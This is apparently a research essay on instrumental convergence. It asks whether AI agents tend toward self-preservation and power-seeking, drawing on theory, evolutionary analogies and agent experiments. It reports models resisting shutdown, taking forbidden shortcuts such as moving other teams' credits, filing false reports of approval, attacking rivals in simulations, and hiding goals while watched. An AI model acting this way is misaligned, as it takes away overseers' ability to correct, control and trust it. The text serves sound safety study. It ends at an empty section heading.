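The inequality doesn't account for any reluctance to break into servers. Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank even if it paid, and a developer might train an agent to behave similarly. Tarsney acknowledges that because of aversions like this, no goal is certain to attract every agent. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But we usually know something about a trained system, because its developers chose the training.

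Turner, who led the 2021 work on power, argues more broadly in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (January 2026) that reality determines which plans are possible and how likely each one is to work, but not which plan the agent picks. That choice also depends on the AI's psychology, by which Turner means anything that affects how it works out its next action, including its goals and the way it searches for plans.

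An agent's most promising plan might be dangerous and have a 90 per cent chance of success, while its best safe plan has an 80 per cent chance. Turner calls this 10-point difference the alignment tax, the chance of success an agent gives up by being safe. In the same environment, an agent that looks only for the highest chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while one that rejects dangerous plans and keeps looking picks the safe one.

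People who control an agent's surroundings can change this tax. If the warehouse staff always grant the request for server access, the tax is zero, because asking is also the best plan. Once they have refused, the tax is 4 points. In the extreme case where no safe plan can succeed, the danger comes from the task, whatever the agent's psychology, but if safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the agent chooses.

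Turner is replying partly to Rob Bensinger, who argued in 2023 that the danger is "in the task itself". In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger imagines picking a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation (a detailed working copy of a human brain on a computer). He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

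He argues that such a difficult task usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do great harm. A plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. People use resources and could be threats, for instance by building a rival AI, so an agent could have reason to harm them without hating them. But the argument is about extremely ambitious tasks, and it gives little reason to expect the same of most plans for counting stock.

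Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence because it is a claim about most successful plans, not most goals. Turner objects that we can't infer what an AI will do from what most plans are like without assuming something about how it selects plans. Weighting plans by length is one such assumption. An AI with an aversion to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people.

Bensinger does offer a premise about selection. He thinks current methods are on course to produce systems that, in the ways that matter, are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation. He and Turner therefore disagree less about whether selection matters than Bensinger's phrase about the task suggests. Turner does not claim that advanced AI will be safe, and he allows that training hard for success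 might by default produce agents that choose dangerous plans.

A commenter on Turner's post defended the use of counting with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by a sliding door. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the particles have more than 55 per cent of them on the left, which is a good basic explanation of why shutting the door will not trap that many on that side. The explanation is still good even though someone could in principle build a device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. The commenter took no firm position on whether plans for ambitious AI projects are like the gas, but wanted a better reply than that an AI could in principle select safe plans.

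This is a fair challenge to Turner, but counting works for the gas only if the number of particles is very large. With ten particles, more than a third of the arrangements have over 55 per cent on the left, so a count would be little help in predicting any particular case. Closing a door in the ordinary way also doesn't tend to sort particles by side, whereas developers train AI systems to favour some plans over others. If most successful plans are dangerous, counting plans will still be a poor guide when training reliably rules out the dangerous ones, but it could be a good guide if training has little effect on how a system plans unfamiliar and very ambitious projects.

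Training can also leave an agent disposed to pursue something that is no longer useful. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, and which came to value collecting keys as well. In an environment with plenty of keys, it ignored the chests and collected keys for their own sake, although they had been a means to opening chests.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how something similar could happen with survival. Suppose people want an agent to shut down and reward it for each step towards shutdown. If it comes to treat those rewards as valuable in themselves, it may have reason to stay on and keep taking steps without ever finishing. A better successor would not remove this reason, because the agent collects the rewards only while it is running.

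## Whether the lessons of evolution carry over to AI

Training can leave an AI agent with dispositions that it never reasoned its way to, much as selection leaves an animal with instincts. This is one reason to think that biology might help us predict what AI agents will do. To get from convergent evolution to AI, we need four premises:

1. Separate lineages repeatedly evolved a trait under some condition.
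2. They did so because the condition makes the trait useful to almost any optimised system, meaning any system that selection, training or design has shaped to do well at something.
3. AI systems meet the same condition.
4. AI systems acquire traits because the traits are useful, either through selection or because the systems choose them as means.

If all four hold, we should expect AI systems to have the trait too.

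The biological evidence supports the premise about repeated evolution only if the premise includes the condition under which a trait is useful. "Plants grow tall where neighbours can shade them" is therefore a much better starting point than "organisms protect themselves". Trees evolved many times, and we understand why height is useful where neighbours compete for light and wasteful elsewhere. Some of the machinery for self-protection, however, comes from common ancestors, and island animals have repeatedly lost defences where predators were scarce. We can therefore hope to carry over to AI only a link between a condition and a trait.

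### One goal or many

Selection favours traits that help organisms reproduce, so a trait could evolve in many lineages and still be useless to an agent with a different goal. Many birds, fish and insects have separately evolved bright colours that attract mates, but a chess robot would have no use for them. Evidence from organisms relies on substantial assumptions about both an agent's final goals and its environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney argues that a result relying on either kind of assumption gives only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's.

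However, a trait that many lineages share can tell us something about their environment. Torpedoes have much the same low-drag shape as sharks and dolphins, although torpedoes do not reproduce and their designers wanted them to sink ships. The shape is useful to anything that has to move fast through water, whatever its purpose.

If we can explain why a trait is useful without mentioning offspring, the explanation may also cover agents with other goals. Height in plants passes this test, because anything that needs light from above can lose it to a taller neighbour. A solar panel on a low roof has the same problem when someone puts up a tower next door. Bright mating colours fail the test, because they are useful for attracting a mate and so producing offspring.

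Self-preservation is harder to classify. Selection favours an organism's survival only as far as it adds to offspring. Similarly, an agent with a goal has reason to preserve itself only as far as its survival advances that goal, which depends on what would replace it, as in the earlier examples with a successor.

Reproduction also differs from most tasks in that it is never complete. A plant with a thousand seeds still does worse than a neighbour with eleven hundred, whereas the warehouse agent can finish its stock count. Organisms may therefore acquire more than an agent with a limited task would. But an organism's body limits what it can use. A squirrel can eat only so much in a winter, while a program might use thousands of extra computers. Studying organisms could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much an AI agent would acquire.

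### Training and use

To decide whether AI systems meet a condition, we have to specify which environment we mean. The training environment consists of the tasks and feedback that shape a system's dispositions. The deployment environment consists of the options, rules and obstacles that the system meets in use. Organisms, similarly, are shaped by their ancestors' environment but live in the present one. The two are usually much alike, but after a sudden change an old trait can become harmful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of our strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes people prone to obesity where food is plentiful. The appetite is evidence about what food our ancestors had, but it is a poor guide to what is useful to eat now.

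An AI agent could likewise keep a habit of self-preservation that was useful only in training, much as the agent mentioned earlier kept collecting keys. Turner's dissertation sketches a scenario in which agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance on the training tasks, and keep pursuing them after becoming much more capable. He adds that the scenario is too specific to come true in detail.

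Suppose a developer trains the warehouse agent in a simulation where an order fails whenever the program stops. Training then rewards the agent for keeping itself running, although in the real warehouse the staff would finish the order by hand. If a replacement completes the work after some shutdowns in the simulation, the agent has much less reason to learn to resist being shut down. Developers can partly decide whether the condition holds in training.

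Another possibility is that the condition holds only in deployment. Marine iguanas that had never met a dog did not know to avoid dogs, but an AI agent might notice new options and reason about them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals behind it. Once the system detected that training had ended, it would seek power more directly.

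Unlike people, who kept their appetite for sugar when their environment changed, the imagined system changes its behaviour in response to the new environment. Testing it in conditions that look like training would therefore reveal little about how it will behave in deployment. But the argument assumes a system that already has broad, misaligned goals and can tell training from deployment, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

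### What training can redirect

The theorems discussed earlier mostly concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli drop this requirement. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The ratio described earlier still holds if each setting that leads to shutdown has n permitted rearrangements that lead elsewhere, all of them different.

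The theorem covers some very simple procedures. In the Pac-Man example, one procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends the player into the ghost only if the number is 1. The player survives for five of the six numbers, although the procedure has no goals. Another procedure sends the player into the ghost whatever the number is, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply to it.

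Turner and Tadepalli also discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards could have made it leave. A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If an agent trained with that algorithm stays in the first room, the reward for the key there must be higher than the reward for the sword. An agent trained with those two rewards swapped would leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because a good method can produce agents for many different tasks.

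Similar counting can give opposite predictions for the same game, depending on whether a change of settings redirects the player's first move or where the player ends up much later. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If the settings reward first moves directly, one of the four fatal moves has the highest reward in at least four-fifths of the arrangements of rewards, leaving aside ties, so the player usually dies. If the settings reward where the player ends up much later, most arrangements favour a place that only a living player can reach, so the player usually climbs down.

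A developer might also be able to redirect the warehouse agent from counting stock to writing reports, but not be able to change how it responds to shutdown. If every version of the training taught it to stop when the staff tell it to, the theorem would give no reason to expect resistance, however flexible it was in other ways.

### Trained agents in new situations

Developers can check what an agent does in training, but they also need to know what it will do in situations that training did not cover. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from an experiment with the game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit everything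 that had happened in training. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

They then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else, and assume that none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Training therefore doesn't limit the rewards of these states, so any rearrangement of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If shutdown is best under one goal, swapping its reward with that of such a state gives a goal under which staying on is better.

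If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, that is nine goals in ten. A state is suitable if the discounted number of visits to it is more than 1. For a state that the agent reaches after k steps and never leaves, this number is

γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.5, the state counts only if the agent can reach it in a single step, but when γ is 0.9, it can be up to 22 steps away. A more patient agent therefore has more suitable states, and a larger share of its possible goals favour staying on.

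Some of this depends on how the model treats rewards. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent that shuts down collects the reward for being off only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it keeps collecting that reward. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which is one of the assumptions they would like later work to relax. If an agent received a small negative reward for each step it kept running, as it might after finishing its work, shutting down would prevent further losses and could easily be the best choice.

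They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. The CoinRun agents do not fit this very well. If their rewards for unfamiliar levels had been random, we would expect them to wander in many directions. Instead they ran to the end of the level, as they had always done. They had learned a goal that was wrong but simple, and it carried over to new levels. An agent that has stopped on request in a thousand warehouses might also stop in the next one, or it might have learned something narrower, such as stopping when a supervisor is watching. The theorem shows that a good record in training does not determine how the agent will behave in new situations if training puts no limits on its goals there. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training comes close to this.

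### Competition or domestication

AI systems might also acquire self-preservation without anyone rewarding it in training, because systems that have it spread further. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because AI meets three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The first is that individuals differ, and AI systems differ in design and abilities. The second is that later individuals resemble earlier ones. New AI systems resemble old ones, even without anything like biological reproduction, because developers reuse successful designs and data. The third is that some variants spread faster than others, and customers adopt some AI systems more than others.

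Hendrycks expects that, under competition, companies and armies that give their AI systems more freedom will outperform those that keep checking them. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will generally do better. A system so deeply involved in daily operations that switching it off causes trouble is also more likely to stay running than one that is easy to switch off.

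Bostrom counts a trait as useful if it helps with the agent's own goal, while Hendrycks counts it as useful if it helps the AI's information to spread. Hendrycks calls his idea "fitness convergence" and contrasts it with instrumental convergence. The two can lead to different predictions. He points out that an AI could spread further by giving up some of its resources to create other AIs, or even by sacrificing itself for similar ones. A model that hands its work over to the next version might do better than one that resists being replaced. He also thinks that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without the obsession.

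Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. The conditions also cover animal breeding, where people choose which animals reproduce. Many dogs are gentle and obedient because breeders bred them to be, and people often kill or refuse to breed a dog that attacks them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in this broad sense, then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

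Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control over reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which ones to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not compete in the wild to produce GPT-5. Domestication does not make AI systems safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

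Hendrycks anticipates this objection and sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may be far from what they would ideally want. He is right that human choice does not guarantee the outcome people hope for. But the example of dogs shows that Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough to predict whether an AI will protect itself, and that we also need to know which systems people keep and why.

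### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on selective breeding began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested whether they could domesticate silver foxes by breeding only the tamest. The team scored hundreds of foxes for tameness in each generation and chose which to breed by that score alone (Dugatkin, 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females were bred.

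Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people came and whined when they left. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that these "elite" foxes made up 2 per cent of the domesticated population in the sixth generation and about 70 per cent later. By the fifteenth generation, stress hormone levels in the domesticated foxes were about half those in wild foxes. The researchers also bred a second line for aggression, and the two lines now differ in the activity of more than a hundred genes in one part of the brain.

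Dugatkin describes the founding foxes as effectively wild, and critics have made their strongest case against this claim. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Those foxes were already unusually friendly. Selection in Siberia therefore seems to have worked mainly on variation already in the population, which would explain the speed of the change. When Belyaev tried the same selection with wild river otters, he had to stop because few bred in captivity.

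Most of the dispute concerns other traits, such as floppy ears and curled tails, which are said to appear in domesticated animals as a side effect of tameness. Lord and colleagues report curled tails in 9 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, but ears that were slow to stand up in only 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of the unselected ones. They also note that chance can produce large differences between small populations, though the managers occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit this. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) replies that Lord and colleagues set their criteria too strictly and that a small core of shared traits is real. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause.

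None of this undermines the change in behaviour, which Lord and colleagues accept is heritable. Selective breeding can therefore quickly reduce a defensive response, at least if the population already varies in it. Selecting for one trait may also change others, which developers might keep in mind when training an AI for obedience. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* also states that domestication experiments reveal such linked changes, but it questions whether a single genetic mechanism explains them.

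The fox test measured how a fox behaved when a person put a hand into its cage. The test worked because the foxes presumably did not know its purpose. An AI system that knows how its developers choose between systems could behave well only while they are watching. The developers might then select for good performance in tests rather than the disposition they want.

### When selection by people gives way

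Developers would most clearly lose control if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, like computer viruses. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, we should expect them to protect themselves and resist being switched off. But they doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their own development to blind selection when they could plan it.

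Control could also weaken while people still make every decision. Suppose a supplier sells two versions of the warehouse agent. Each year, customers remove 30 of every 100 copies of the first version, which is easy to uninstall, but only 10 of every 100 of the second, which has become entangled with their other systems. If buyers can tell the versions apart and prefer the removable one, the removable version might gain 40 new copies for every 100 in use, while the other gains 10. The removable version then grows by 10 per cent a year and the entangled one doesn't grow.

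If buyers can't tell the removable version from the entangled one, each might gain 25 copies per 100 a year. The removable version would then shrink by 5 per cent a year, while the entangled one would grow by 15 per cent. Starting from equal numbers, the entangled version would be nearly seven times as common after ten years, even though no customer wanted an agent that is hard to remove. The supplier might prefer this result, since customers who can't easily leave keep paying.

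Boudry and Friederich's examples of technologies that became safer under competition fit the same pattern, because buyers or regulators could recognise the danger and punish it. Airlines advertise their safety records, passengers hear about disasters, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant.

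Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and because even its makers don't understand its inner workings, but they point out that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about genes. However, understanding the mechanism matters less than being able to see the trait. Breeders could usually see the traits they cared about, and where they couldn't, things sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

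Boudry and Friederich have another reply to the worry that an AI will hide its selfishness from the people who select it. An AI that hides selfish motives must already have them, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, every generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and responding. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it works less well if selection is not the only source of such motives. An agent with an ordinary goal might hide it because it sees that its developers would change the goal if they knew of it. Boudry and Friederich explicitly exclude instrumental convergence from their paper, so their comparison with domestication does not rule this out.

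AI systems may also take over more of the work of designing, testing and choosing their successors. Hendrycks expects this to reduce people's influence over how AI systems behave. How much it does so would depend on whether people still set the criteria and can check the results. He thinks competitive pressure will be strong if AI systems change quickly, there are many different kinds and their developers compete hard. He recommends cooperation between companies and countries, which could weaken this pressure.

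### Counting independent cases

We could also test the inference by checking whether AI systems converge on self-preservation. But similar behavior across many systems would not be enough, because they may not have developed it independently. Thousands of feathered species likewise count as one case of feathers evolving, because they inherited feathers from a common ancestor. Hendrycks notes that even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. AI systems can also imitate earlier systems or learn from data that those systems produced.

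Innovations also pass between AI lineages when neither descends from the other. Boudry and Friederich compare this to bacteria, which often take up genes from other species. If a gene for antibiotic resistance passes from one species to another, both are resistant, but the gene has arisen only once. AI companies copy competitors' ideas, and some publish their models, so it is hard to tell which lineages are separate.

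Suppose researchers find that eight of 12 AI agents resist shutdown. If all 12 were built on three underlying models, the behaviour has at most three origins in those models. If the three models learned it from the same stories about machines that turn on their makers, it may have only one. Retraining a single model with different random numbers doesn't add independent cases, because the runs share a design and training data, much as the populations in a parallel replay of evolution share an ancestor.

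To count cases of convergence fairly, researchers would need models that different teams had trained on separately collected data, none of it generated by the other models. The data should not describe AI systems that resist shutdown, because the models might imitate what they read. The models should also have different final goals, since the thesis is about goals, and should not resist shutdown before they meet the condition under study. Researchers would have to fix a narrow definition of resistance in advance and report every model that met the condition but did not resist. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of listing cases of convergent evolution without asking how many lineages had the opportunity to converge.

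Leading models are unlikely to satisfy all of this. Agents that learn entirely in simulated worlds, with no human text, come closer to being independent, but they are usually much simpler and may not be able to represent shutdown at all. Researchers can still learn about the environment's effect from a single model by changing only its surroundings. A difference in behaviour would show that the surroundings matter for that model, but researchers would need separately developed models to test whether they matter for others.

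## Experiments that change an AI agent's environment

Several research groups have kept a model the same and changed its environment. They used language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can act as agents when software lets them run commands and read the results. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the environment most systematically. It gave ten models the same seven office-like tasks, each in eight versions.

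### Seven tasks in eight versions

In one task, a team has run out of cloud-computing credits, and its services will slow down in six hours. The approved procedure is to scale back the team's own services, request an extension and record the outcome. The agent can also use a tool that moves credits from another team, although such transfers need the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must finish an analysis on a machine that will soon shut down permanently, and it could interfere to keep the machine running. These shortcuts are modest examples of resource acquisition and self-preservation. Other shortcuts, such as overriding a pause for maintenance, are closer to ordinary rule-breaking, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count them all together.

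In version A, the rules forbid the shortcut, the shortcut would help, and the approved route also works. Each of the other versions changes one feature.

| Version | What is different | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 4 |
| B | As A, but someone is watching | 6 |
| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 |
| E | As D, with existential language added | 3 |
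| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| G | As F, but the shortcut does not help | 1 |
| H | As A, but the approved route does not work | 37 |

Each model did every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the files and settings afterwards, so the score did not depend on an agent's account of what it had done. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, including two cases that the researchers added by hand. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for A and H, and the other counts in the table follow from the total and the differences they report.

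Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This fits the earlier example of the second server, where breaking in could still be worthwhile after the staff had refused access. In more than four-fifths of the runs in version H, however, the agents did not take the shortcut, and they usually left the task unfinished.

The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions F and G, but it helped only in F. The models almost never took it in G, where the rate was 7.6 points lower. This is good evidence that they treated the shortcut as a means to an end. But taking it in F broke no rule, so the comparison is weaker evidence about why an agent would take a shortcut that the rules forbid.

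Higher stakes made no difference, but the approved route worked in both high-stakes versions. In all the versions where that route worked, the agents completed 98.9 per cent of their tasks, so the shortcut could add very little to their chance of success. The experiment didn't test whether higher stakes matter when the approved route is blocked.

The records of the runs also suggest that the agents took shortcuts for the sake of the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other language models review the 86 cases, and the reviewers found a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. (In the other three cases the scoring program had probably made a mistake.)

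In two runs of the credits task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each scaled back the team's services and found that they were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and said that the finance department could sort out the accounts later. In a few other runs, the agent's final report was false. In one, the agent wrote that finance had approved a transfer that nobody had authorised, though a false report does not prove that the model meant to deceive.

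In a small follow-up, the researchers repeated version H with two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the rule specifically in the prompt. A third change gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck, and counted such a report as completing the task. This also cut shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs, and 14 of the 18 ended with a report. In Turner's terms, the third change lowered the alignment tax, because a safe plan could now succeed.

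Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues draw cautious conclusions because the benchmark records actions and not motives, the tasks are short, and no real users or lasting consequences are involved. In Version H, the approved route fails and the agent also has the means to get around the obstacle, so the effect might be smaller in an office where a blocked agent has no such means.

### Requests to stop

The best-known experiment on shutdown is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who released it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they asked 13 models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95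 per cent of runs.

Clearer instructions removed most of this resistance. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others.

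In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, strengthened the instruction further and also told three models how to carry out the shutdown. The resistance disappeared completely, and it did not return when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result.

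This counts against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. A model that has to choose between finishing its problems and obeying a shutdown message may stay on to finish them, much as Omohundro's chess robot stays on to play. Once the instructions put the shutdown first, staying on no longer serves the model's goal. The experiments suggest that people can easily remove the reason for resisting when they set the goal themselves and can state their priorities. They provide little evidence about an agent that acquired a different goal in training.

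A model may also ignore a request to stop because it doubts that the request is real. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the signature of a trusted operator. They counted a model as not complying if it postponed, refused or carried on working.

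The 63,000 trials covered seven models and six kinds of request, and used tasks from two benchmarks and recorded sessions with real software developers. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions.

The rates were usually much higher in a smaller set of trials where the request was plain text and the model could not check it. Biyani and colleagues also planted false requests in the data that agents read while working. The right response to these requests was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

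| Model | Did not comply, with a check | Did not comply, without a check | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5's results show why a single rate can mislead. Without a check, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. With a check, it obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark. Its apparent resistance may therefore have been mostly caution about who was giving the order. However, the trials with a check also named the trusted operator and reminded the model that it could verify the request, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the signature.

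In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt does not explain every case. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model put the task first, and in others it pointed to work that was almost finished. In 18.5 per cent of the failures, it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which suggests that some were due to confusion. A separate model sorted these explanations, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

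Compliance also varied with the kind of request. In all three settings, the models complied most often when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. An instrumental explanation would predict this, because staying on cannot help to complete a task that nobody wants any more. On SWE-bench, warnings that the agent had nearly used up its budget produced the most failures to comply, and at least one model took such a warning as a reason to finish quickly. But the differences were small in some settings, and the messages varied in wording as well as in the reason they gave.

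A threat of shutdown did not have a consistent effect either. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models look after a simulated computer system through a series of ten tasks. In half of the runs, the model was warned that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. In half, independently of the warning, it was told that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Another model judged whether the agent had taken resources, access or control that the task did not require. It found such behaviour in 2.00 per cent of tasks with neither message, 1.00 per cent with the threat alone, and 2.14 per cent with the review message, whether or not there was also a threat.

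These figures come from 700 tasks per condition, so the drop under the threat alone is seven cases and may be chance. An agent could also escape the threat by doing its job well. Claude Opus 4.6 often did this, going back to repair earlier failures and openly saying that it wanted to stay above 70 per cent. This is self-preservation in a loose sense, like the warehouse agent asking for another hour, and is very different from disabling an off switch.

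When the models received a security alert telling them to abandon their work, some refused much more often. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine, although it contained the correct code. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking. The models had no signature to check, so the refusals could have the same cause as many of those in ShutdownMod.

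### Scarcity in simulated worlds

Other researchers have made resources scarce, which is closer to what biologists do when they limit a population's food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents search a grid for food. Their agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

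In one test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. There was no matching test of two neighbours with plenty of energy, so we can't tell how much of the aggression was due to scarcity. The researchers do not state the number of trials, but the rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six for each model.

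The description of the situation mattered at least as much for some models. When the prompt also described the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o may have a real survival instinct that the word "game" suppressed. The model could equally have been playing whatever role the prompt seemed to call for.

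In a second test, agents were told to collect a treasure. Every model but one always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for four of the eight models. Turning back could have been a sensible response to a task that looked impossible, rather than self-preservation at the expense of the task, because an agent that dies on the way does not collect the treasure. Three models that always went ahead made only about half as much progress as on the safe path, which suggests that they may have died before reaching the treasure.

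*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) compared three resource levels. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described tapping the grid as forbidden and harmful to people. At the lowest resource level, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two levels, they started with enough power to survive.

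Across 11 models and 570 runs, scarcity substantially increased the use of the forbidden grid in nearly half of the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model hardly ever used it, however scarce power was. Some others used it even when they had plenty of power, up to 36 times in one simulation. They didn't need it to survive, so they may have misjudged their needs or treated more power as better. Mohammadi and Yavari had assigned survival as the goal, so the experiment shows what the models would do to survive, but not whether they would adopt survival as a means to another goal.

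Scarcity had weaker or more mixed effects in two simulations of work and trade. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misleading or otherwise improper messages (95 per cent interval 1.09 to 2.29). When other models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.4, with intervals that included no effect. The data cannot show whether these agents misled others to get supplies or were too busy to check their facts. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs from which agents could earn energy. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small ones stayed active throughout and worked as efficiently as before, perhaps because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to find.

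### Different models in the same environment

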